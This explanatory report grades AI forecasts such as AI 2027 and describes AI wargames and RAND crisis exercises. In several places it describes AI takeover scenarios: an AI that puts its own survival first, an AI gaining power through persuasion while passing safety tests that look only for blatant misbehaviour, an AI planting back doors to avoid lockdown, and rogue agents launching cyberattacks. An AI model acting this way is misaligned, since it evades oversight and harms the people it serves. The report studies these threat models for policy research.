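A more serious weakness is the assumption of a constant pace. By February 2026, ten months at 65% speed had covered 6.5 months of the story, leaving 14.5 months of it before the events of January 2027. If reality had then moved at the story's speed, those events would have arrived around April 2027, eight months earlier than the simple calculation predicts. If the pace had dropped to 40%, they would have arrived in early 2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved its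 takeoff estimate from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Zvi argues more generally that small changes in the acceleration of an exponential trend can shift the dates dramatically.

Dividing by a constant also lengthens the takeoff from 11 months to 17. But its length depends on how well AI can do research and how quickly the easy improvements run out, and revenue and test scores from 2025 are very weak evidence about either.

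Such a calculation can quickly become outdated, as the November figures show. From METR's investigation of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that the story reaches five months later. On this measure, 24 months of the story's progress had taken 19 months, a pace of about 126%. In February the group had given its worst grade to a closely related measure, uplift. AI's contribution to research may have jumped since then, or the February estimate may have been too low, or METR's too high. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as agreeing that AI is speeding up its research, but even he found it "hard to say exactly how much".

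The five-month lead also doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole scenario. On the real research tasks Naam examined, OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* predicted. Naam still called many of the forecasters' earlier predictions stunningly accurate.

### Outside graders

An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. In spring 2026, it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 27 of the 53, or 51%. The share rises to 61% if the predictions that are not yet testable are excluded, and to 87% if the emerging ones are excluded too. All three percentages are correct, so a headline figure means little unless the grader explains which predictions it excludes.

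The tracker's creator noticed that predictions about security risks were coming true earlier than predictions about general ability. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws in spring 2026. The tracker compared it to Agent-2, which appears in the story in January 2027, and counted the prediction as fulfilled about a year early.

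FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared the same model's hacking skills to a passage in the chapter on late 2025, where Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. By this comparison, the prediction came true several months late. Both comparisons are defensible, so whether this kind of prediction came true early or late is partly a matter of judgment.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reviewed its own forecast as well as the scenario. In 2025 it had worked with the *AI 2027* team on the timelines forecast and was the most cautious participant, with a median of 2032 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. It expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. A year later it still thought these obstacles were real, but moved its median to 2031 because so many events had resembled the scenario.

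Some of the resemblances are loose. In the scenario's chapter on May 2027, the leading company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compared this to February 2026, when the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A federal judge later blocked the decision. In both events, officials treat concern about safety as disloyalty, but one affected a few staff and the other a whole company. FutureSearch admitted that it could not measure how many of a story's details were right or how close they came. It also noted that China had played a much smaller part than in the scenario.

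### Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness* is a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. It forecasts AGI by 2027, an intelligence explosion soon after, and a race with China that would push the US government into running its own AI project. Two years later, Edison (2026) graded eight of the essay's main predictions.

| Grade | Predictions |
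|---|---|
| On track | AI outperforms college graduates at office work by 2025–26; effective compute grows about tenfold a year; investment heads towards a trillion dollars |
| Wrong | Open-source AI fades, leaving the US with a lasting lead |
| Open | AGI by 2027; a US government AGI project by 2027–28 |
| Too early | An intelligence explosion in 2027–29; superintelligence and a decisive military advantage in the 2030s |

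Three of the four predictions that Edison could settle were on track, but all three mainly continued existing trends. The failed prediction matters more to the essay's policy advice. Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to guard their models and methods like state secrets so that China could not catch up. By mid-2026, freely downloadable Chinese models were only about three to six months behind the best American ones. Secrecy might still delay China's access to the technology, but not for long. One reader replied that a gap of a few months could still matter a great deal in an arms race, and that the prediction had failed, but not clearly.

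Edison said in advance that the prediction would go back to "open" if the gap widened beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Setting a condition like this makes it harder to adjust the standard afterwards, and few other graders have done anything similar. Edison also disclosed that AI probably wrote more than 30% of the post. Anthropic's model Claude did most of the analysis in another evaluation, from March 2026. If graders rely on similar AI models and the same news reports, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

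### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

A scenario's errors matter less if everybody else made larger ones. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) compared several groups and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

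| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard maths problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
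| AI solves a famous open maths problem (median AI researcher, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests but still expected far too little progress. On the maths problem, Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. One mistake was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, when on an exponential trend it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd also hedged between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026, however, looks too high. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

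Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd relies on the authors' own figure of 70–90% for overall pace, so the ranking is only partly independent of their self-assessment. An 18-month period of unusually fast AI progress also favours anyone who habitually predicts it. The same people would have scored badly if the trend had returned to its earlier rate, and we cannot tell from Todd's data which forecasters had good reasons and which always expect fast progress.

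The AI Futures Project's February review makes a narrower comparison, between *AI 2027* and a survey that asked forecasters about 2025. The respondents also overestimated SWE-bench, predicting 88% by the end of the year against an actual 81%. *AI 2027* did clearly better on revenue. It was within about 10% for the leading company, while the respondents predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual combined revenue.

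### Problems with grading a story

Ordinary forecasts come with probabilities, so a grader can score them with a formula such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Sentences in a scenario have no probabilities attached, so a grader can't distinguish a confident mistake from a detail that the writer thought had a one-in-five chance and included to keep the plot moving.

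A scenario's writers may even expect events to move more slowly than their story. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested thinking of *AI 2027* as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028 when it came out. If the story's explosion comes in mid-2027 and his median was mid-2028, he expected the story's 27 months of events to take 39 months, which is 69% of the story's pace. The February grade of 65% was therefore slightly below the pace Kokotajlo expected, but far below the 100% implied by taking the story's dates literally.

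Some predictions are too easy to be informative. Much of the scenario's late-2025 chapter explains how companies train a model to follow a written list of principles, which the authors admit was already true when they published. Others are vague. In the same chapter, developers "frequently" update their models. The authors marked this as correct, but one reader, who had imagined daily or weekly retraining on the latest news, would have given it a B or B minus.

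Many predictions also succeed or fail together. For example, those about revenue, valuations and data centres all depend on whether investors and customers keep spending on AI. If 15 predictions were independent and each had a 50% chance, all of them would come true about once in 33,000 tries, but if they all depended on the same coin toss, they would all come true half the time. *AI 2027*'s predictions lie between these extremes, so its number of hits overstates how much it got right independently.

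The correct predictions so far also come from the part of the scenario that was easier to predict, in which existing trends mostly continue. A reader could accept every good grade for 2025 and 2026 and still doubt that AI research will run 50 times faster by September 2027. The authors expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

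Self-grading adds a conflict of interest, but here it does not seem to have inflated the grades much. The authors' February grade was lower than the one an outsider gave in autumn 2025, and they chose the average that made them look worse. They have more influence over which predictions enter the list and when they leave it, as in August. A fixed list, agreed with an outside grader at publication, would have avoided this.

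Finally, people pay more attention to authors who turned out to be right. If 100 people each wrote a scenario with a 2% chance of being strikingly accurate through luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded, and readers would mostly hear about that one. Few people would still discuss Kokotajlo's 2021 essay if most of it had been wrong. He has pointed out that some AI company leaders and researchers wrongly expected AGI by now, but thinks far more people dismissed it as science fiction. *AI 2027* is a better test of his skill, because it was famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be. Collier asked how much the success of the first scenario should increase trust in the second, and Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said the second covers fewer years but more technological change.

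## What happens when players race to build advanced AI in a game?

The AI race game Intelligence Rising grew out of a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. One of the three was Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the role-play "did not end well".

For the first two years, players could try anything. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. To keep play realistic without being timid, they suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. The outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about how technology and politics work (their "world model"). From 2019 the designers added more rules, which, according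 to CSER, made games more consistent and reduced the expertise needed to run them.

### The rules

Two of the four teams play the US and Chinese governments. The other two play technology companies, usually Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. Each team has scores for hard power (its military strength), soft power (its influence), cyber power and budget. It also has a supply of AI talent, which represents researchers, data and computing power combined. A separate score out of ten tracks global stability.

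Teams use their talent to advance along a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries depend on earlier ones. The online version has two lanes, one for language and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, research can lead to AGI, which in this game means a single AI pursuing goals, or to "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of more specialised systems. Either counts as transformative AI.

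According to the slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins by developing transformative AI safely or by keeping its budget or one of its powers three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if any team develops transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. A game has four to six turns of about half an hour, each representing two years.

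### One turn

The following turn is invented, but most of its moves come from the facilitators' examples of real play. The teams first negotiate, publicly or privately. Each team then chooses two policy actions, at least one of which must be public, and assigns all of its AI talent. No team knows what the others have chosen.

The US offers more visas to AI researchers and tries to interest Alphabet in a joint strategy. Tencent pays for university scholarships. China announces an investment in chip factories and secretly sends hackers to copy Alphabet's research. Alphabet opens a research centre in Europe, runs a publicity campaign, and puts three units of talent into a general language model.

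The facilitator now resolves everything at once. For research, the facilitator rolls one six-sided die per unit of talent, and each five or six is a success. If one success is enough, Alphabet has a 70% chance of getting its model with three units of talent (1 − (2/3)³), compared with 33% with one. The model gives Alphabet another unit of talent. It also unlocks a text-completion product that would add a point to its budget, and automated propaganda that would add a point of soft power.

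The policy actions have no fixed effects. The facilitator judges how many researchers the visas attract and how good Alphabet's defences are, usually with the help of dice. China learns privately whether its hackers succeeded, and then the facilitator tells everyone the public news. Developing the propaganda system creates a "concern", a harm that can reduce global stability until somebody deals with it. A government that spends an action dealing with the concern has only one left for everything else. Every second turn, the US has an election, which the facilitator decides with dice after considering factors such as unemployment and foreign interference.

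A team that reaches transformative AI rolls to see whether its system is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds. If several teams reach it at the same time, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system spoils the outcome for everyone. For example, if three teams each had an 80% chance of a safe system, the chance that all three were safe would be 51%.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

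Three people who had helped create the game ran 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected these facilitators' observations. Existing groups, such as university courses, think tanks and AI companies, arranged 38 of the sessions, usually with 8 to 12 players. The other five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. In at least 25 of the games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

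The facilitators were supposed to complete a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking eleven themes by prominence. They did so for 17 games, or 40%. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, used the forms to prepare reminders for each facilitator. Each facilitator separately listed answers to three broad questions, and then they met to sort the answers into twelve clusters of recurring patterns.

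Players formed blocs along national lines. The Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the organisers had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. American companies also tended to side with their government, but they bargained for favours and acted without its knowledge more often than the Chinese company did.

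Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Much of it was covert, so teams often discovered near the end that they had lost their lead. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI and the other in cyber power, which gave the second bloc a reason to steal and a good chance of success.

Often, more than one team reached transformative AI on the final turn, sometimes after a published breakthrough had helped them all. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. China invaded Taiwan for its chip factories in around a third of the most recent games. The invasions slowed Western companies but didn't stop them, and made the world less stable.

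Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly, and cheating was common in those games. The best outcomes came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Company teams spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but they cut corners once they came close to winning. The facilitators almost always asked teams about to deploy transformative AI whether they wanted to wait, and report that no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

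Running the games also made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI. They became more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries, partly because teams had often taken safety seriously in the games China won.

The study records experienced people's impressions. It mostly uses words such as "often" and "in most games", so a reader can't tell whether a pattern appeared in 25 games or in 40. For many of the 26 games without a form, the facilitators had to rely on memories, sometimes from almost four years earlier. They had also discussed their games with each other throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. The study acknowledges these problems, as well as the larger one that the same people designed the game, ran it and wrote the study.

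### Patterns that came from the rules

Some of the patterns follow closely from decisions that the designers or facilitators had made before the players arrived.

| What happened in the games | What made it more likely |
|---|---|
| AI advanced very quickly | The designers chose a pace faster than their own median forecasts |
| Companies stayed ahead of governments | The designers let companies race ahead unless governments acted early |
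| The US found it harder than China to nationalise AI companies | Facilitators made the US pass extra checks, representing Congress and the courts |
| American policy changed abruptly | The US had an election every two turns |
| Teams cheated on agreements | Facilitators could ask each party in secret whether it wanted to comply |
| Global stability fell | New AI products kept creating concerns |

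These rules may well be realistic. American companies can challenge their government in court, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that progress up to 2024 was closer to the game's accelerated pace than they had expected. But the evidence for such rules has to come from outside the game. If the facilitator makes nationalisation difficult and the US then rarely nationalises anything, that result is not evidence about American politics.

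In other cases it is hard to tell whether the players or the rules produced a result. Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared, and the facilitators concluded that governments need outside experts to help them think of better policies. But the rules gave a team only two actions every two years, which left little room for foresight. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on research into ways of governing advanced AI. Comparing games with and without it could have shown whether the teams mainly lacked ideas, but the study left out all the games that used it.

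We learn more about the players from their refusal to delay deployment, because they could have chosen to delay. But the rules reward a team for deploying first, and the players know the session will soon end, whereas a real company that took such a risk would have to live with the result.

The behaviour of the Chinese teams is the weakest evidence about the real world. Most players came from Europe or the US, and the facilitators saw that they were more comfortable playing Western roles. The facilitators were not sure that even confident players portrayed their roles accurately. American players struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. The finding that China takes safety at least as seriously as the US may therefore reflect only how educated Westerners imagine the Chinese government.

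The choice of teams matters too. In early experiments, players without advanced AI or the power to regulate it could do little to change the outcome, so the designers concentrated on two governments and their large companies. The designers later acknowledged that this left out the start-ups that were producing the best AI systems.

### How one treaty collapsed

The players of one online game published detailed accounts that show what led to some of the decisions. The US team spent six years of game time negotiating the Singapore Agreement, which players named after the voice channel where they held most of the talks. Under it, the US would stop Alphabet from making its AI more capable, China would do the same with Tencent, and everyone would publish their safety research. Companies that no player controlled had not signed, and they kept advancing.

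Meanwhile, China built up its cyber power until it was close to winning. To stop it from winning, the US quietly told Alphabet it would overlook research into a cyber weapon. Alphabet instead openly researched human-level decision-making, which led directly to AGI. The US had already used both of its actions, and its player could not think of a response in the about two minutes available. China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. A newly elected US president retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China won anyway.

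A real government would not have had to wait for its next turn. The US player later thought it might have worked to shout out an emergency order and let the facilitator rule on it. The same player regretted that the game allowed one team to win or all teams to lose, but not all teams to win together. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but had not understood how. The facilitator, who was caught off guard, said afterwards that dice should have decided whether Alphabet could hide the project.

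China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned, in a private call, that other countries would condone the use of military force. The idea for the attack therefore came partly from the facilitator, which makes it weaker evidence that China would bomb an American company to stop AGI.

China's team then chose to spend years checking its transformative AI before fully deploying it. This is hard to reconcile with the facilitators' statement that no team had delayed for safety reasons, although the game may not have been one of the 43.

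### The AI Futures Project's exercise

Intelligence Rising covers a decade or more, whereas the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise focuses on the months in which AI becomes superhuman. The original version starts at the April 2027 point in the group's scenario *AI 2027*, when an American company has a superhuman coder and China has a stolen copy. The group chose this moment because it was the last point where the story felt anywhere close to a robust prediction, and because governments would consider extreme measures from then on.

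Each player represents a person or an organisation and tries to act as it would in reality. A session in Munich had roles ranging from Xi Jinping to the New York Times, and allowed about ten minutes for each month of game time. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a later version that starts in January 2028, with turns of about 30 minutes that each cover one to three months. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays everyone not represented by a player and decides what happens when players' actions conflict, rolling dice if the outcome is really uncertain.

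One player, or sometimes more, acts as the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes taking this role in a game with about a dozen people. Others played the US president and a chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Over the following rounds it became more capable, at the pace set out in *AI 2027*.

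Drawing the AI's values at random stops the player from simply choosing a villain. But the organisers set the odds, so the share of games with a misaligned AI is no evidence of how often real AI systems will be misaligned. The pace of progress is an assumption too. *AI 2027* drew on AI Futures Project's early exercises, and later exercises take their timetable from *AI 2027*. Players can explore what people might do if AI advanced that quickly, but their games can't confirm that it will.

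Adler also points out that a human player's plans are probably all worse than a superintelligence's. The organisers therefore have to assume how much better the AI would do, and different assumptions could turn a failed takeover into a successful one.

The AI Futures Project reports that every game is different, but most end with the development of superintelligence. The AI follows its developers' intentions in only some games, and some governments are so inattentive that they hand power to the leading company. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan happens in some, and a few have led to a third world war.

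### A cautious America and a cautious China

Thomas Kwa of METR played two versions of the exercise. In the first, based on Plan A, the US government was much more competent and more concerned about AI than Kwa expects the real one to be. It led an international effort to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The AIs easily won the second version, called "Optimal China", in which the Chinese government was the competent and concerned one and considered American dominance of AI as unacceptable as human extinction.

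Kwa attributed this to bargaining power. If talks fail, the US can return to a race it is likely to win, provided it accepts some risk of losing control of its AI. China therefore has good reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. A worried China has much less to offer an American government that does not share its fears. In the game, even economic partners such as Brazil would not back China's proposal, because they were afraid of opposing the US.

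This argument is useful and can be assessed without the game, but the two results add little to it. If the humans had a 50% chance of winning each game, regardless of which government was cautious, they would still win the first and lose the second a quarter of the time. The organisers also drew the AI's goals at random, so the AI may have been harder to control in one game than in the other. Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy, and an earlier start might have helped China.

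The AI in the second game sought power but obeyed some ethical limits. The American companies found no problem in their safety tests because they looked mainly for blatant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. It gained influence chiefly by persuasion. Once AI advice became good enough, every important person needed an AI adviser, and the AIs took advantage of any conflict between humans. Kwa was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. If they are less persuasive, a takeover would be much harder, but it would still be worth checking whether real safety tests have the same weakness.

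### How much depends on the facilitator?

Other open-ended games rely even more on the facilitator. In The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix, about 40 players act for AI companies, governments, investors, the public and AI itself over three rounds. A game designer who attended a preview in Berkeley complained in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* that it had no system of resources. The OpenAI team could release a new model simply by announcing it, and only the facilitator's discretion limited what a team could do in a turn. Another player, who had also tried the AI Futures Project's exercise, wanted to trust both games to respond accurately to creative strategies but felt that they depended on hurried rulings.

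The designer's remedy is to limit what teams can do by giving them fixed amounts of five resources, including computing power, talent and capital. Two facilitators would then be less likely to disagree about whether a company could afford a new chip factory. The designer has to choose the amounts, so some of the judgement moves from the facilitator to the designer. This is still an improvement because people can inspect a written rule before the game and change it for the next one.

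Strict rules also have drawbacks. War Room, a publication of the US Army War College, warns that classroom wargames can simplify a situation until it is no longer realistic, and that players may focus on the rules instead of the subject. In AI games, strict rules could also exclude the unexpected moves that make a game worth playing. Avin and colleagues used a different safeguard in their early games. After each game, the facilitator revealed what had happened in secret, and players could record any ruling they disagreed with.

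Players can overlook strategies whatever the rules of the game. One reader of *AI 2027* asked why the misaligned Agent-4 had not protected itself before staff locked its shared memory, perhaps by planting a back door in the company's network or letting a competitor steal a copy of it. One of the scenario's authors replied that none of this had happened in the group's wargames, and that the players may have lacked imagination. A strategy could be obvious to a superintelligence even if no player used it in 25 games.

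Even a result that recurs in every run may reflect the game's design. In September 2025, the organisation Sentient Futures adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise to explore the future of animal welfare, and ran it in Warsaw with 19 leaders of the animal movement. Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* reports that every run, including earlier ones, ended with the US and China heading for war, and that concerns about food security pushed animal welfare aside. The organisers don't treat this as a prediction. They built each version from an exercise about a race between those two countries, and said that next time they would make players focus more of their actions on animals.

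Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run their own AI games in other parts of the world, with other kinds of players. If Chinese officials playing under different rules also formed national blocs and refused to delay deployment, it would be much harder to attribute those results to the designers of Intelligence Rising.

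## What do players do when they must handle an AI crisis as national leaders?

Players of Intelligence Rising create most of their crises themselves, over several turns. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises begin with a crisis already under way, and players have two hours to decide how a government should respond.

RAND first used the method to study nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) summarises a project for the US Air Force in which teams read about a nuclear attack on the US, an ally or another country and then worked out a policy response.

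*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI crisis game in which 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. The facilitator acts as the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss options that their fictional staff have drawn up, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players make new recommendations and reconsider their earlier ones. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what the government could have done to prevent it.

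The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Players represent the interests of their assigned office, but they are not bound by them and need not imitate anyone who has held it. They need no preparation, so it is easy to repeat a scenario with different groups. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

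### Why start with a crisis?

Smith and colleagues argue that the US government will probably make policy on AGI mainly in response to one incident after another, rather than in advance, because AGI's effects could be very large and are hard to foresee.

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives three examples of crises that overturned a president's plans. George W. Bush planned to reduce America's commitments abroad before the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back in, and Joe Biden wanted stable relations with Russia until it invaded Ukraine. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest cases. The examples don't show how much better a government would have done with a contingency plan.

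In an interview in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), RAND vice president Jim Mitre said he did not know how AI was most likely to develop over the next five years, but thought the possible consequences were serious enough to prepare for anyway. He also warned against planning for only one danger. A crash programme to build AGI first might keep the US ahead but provoke China into racing, while a moratorium might prevent a loss of control but let China take the lead.

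The exercises are designed to find out what leaders would need to make decisions in a crisis. A notetaker records which judgements the players struggle to make, which capabilities they wish the government had, and which response plans, or "playbooks", they wish somebody had already written and tested. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

| Scenario | Runs | Premise |
|---|---|---|
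| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Uncontrolled AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a crash programme to build AGI, and an American company says it already has it |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits Americans' anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure |
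| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 together | AI disrupts the economy |

### Robot Insurgency

The first briefing describes a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the US. The attackers have targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible.

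In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | What it would mean for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | China is the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China would be a useful member |
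| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | The US needs China's help at once |

The government could not do all of this. It would be very hard to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation on network security. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the players put the chance that China did it at 50%, a rogue AI at 30% and terrorists at 20%. Mobilising against China, the most likely suspect, would then have a 50% chance of threatening a country whose help the US needs.

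Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. A mistake about the attacker's identity could then do more harm, since the government would be acting forcefully before it knew who was responsible. Players called some measures "no-regret" options because they made sense whoever the attacker was. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

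A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. A group that spent the first week preparing for war with China would now have to ask China for help.

In every run, players wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They wanted a back channel to China set up before the crisis, and backups that could restore essential services. They also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines selectively, but doubted that the government could, because it would need to know which machines were in use and get cooperation from their manufacturers, some of them foreign. Since a compromised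 machine might ignore a remote command, some players suggested building physical switches into the hardware. Others worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

Two of the groups discussed the public's role and could not agree on it. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a form of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

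Players in only one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks everyone planned to use to coordinate the response. The other groups missed a serious problem, since almost every proposal relied on talking to companies and foreign governments. This is also a good reason to repeat an exercise with new people.

Smith and colleagues list the need to identify the attacker as a main finding. The designers made this result likely by withholding the attacker's identity and asking players how to deal with the uncertainty. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, and people who never played the game can check the reasoning behind it.

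### Two Moonshots

In the first turn of Two Moonshots, US intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players first had to decide whether to believe these technical claims, since a company asking for help has a reason to exaggerate and China's deadline might be unrealistic. Players then debated whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected one were more willing to risk destabilising relations with China, and wanted to act faster than the government's usual procedures allow.

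Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold China's back. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how much time the government had, because they meant different things by AGI. To help American companies, players often suggested more investment and looser energy regulations, and some proposed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

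Players who received the same briefing therefore gave opposite advice, depending largely on what they already believed. If RAND had invited more people who worry mainly about China, more of the advice would probably have favoured racing. The number of players who recommended a policy would therefore be weak evidence of whether real leaders would choose it. But the exercise identified a question that analysts could study before any crisis: how long an advantage from building AGI first would last.

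### Pandemics, unrest and unemployment

The ten runs of Viral Uplift involved 119 participants. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. Players also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Watching groups that already have laboratories and expertise may be enough if AI mainly helps those groups, but there may be too many people to watch if AI lets many more of them make a dangerous virus.

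The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is one of the more convincing recommendations from the series because it would also help against natural pandemics and does not require settling the argument about AI.

In Societal Warfare, China runs a propaganda campaign about job losses and AI safety before the physical attacks begin. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to separate genuine protest from foreign influence in time to respond. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. Players also concluded that the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because it was convincing. They were interpreting a story in which the designers had already decided that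 the campaign would succeed, though their explanation may be true of real propaganda.

The economic games deal with a slower crisis. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, players in nearly every game warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond. If the economy grew while employment fell, income tax revenue would shrink just as demand for public spending rose. Faster adoption of AI might make this worse, but slower adoption might mean falling behind China, and the players found no easy solution. The report recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency funds in advance, so that payments could start once job losses passed a set threshold.

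RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also includes the Business and Civil Society scenario, along with Cyber Surprise, Remote Control and two scenarios about energy. It covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. The economic report also covers 26, from April 2025 to May 2026, and the two sets probably overlap, so adding them together would overstate the evidence. Combining scenarios can reveal shared needs, but it makes it harder to tell which premise led players to a particular conclusion.

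### Common findings

Players in very different crises often lacked the same things. In both Robot Insurgency and Societal Warfare, they could not quickly identify the attacker. In Two Moonshots, they knew who was making the claims but not whether the claims were true. Tracing an attack is largely a job for intelligence agencies and network operators, whereas checking a claim about AGI requires people who can test the system.

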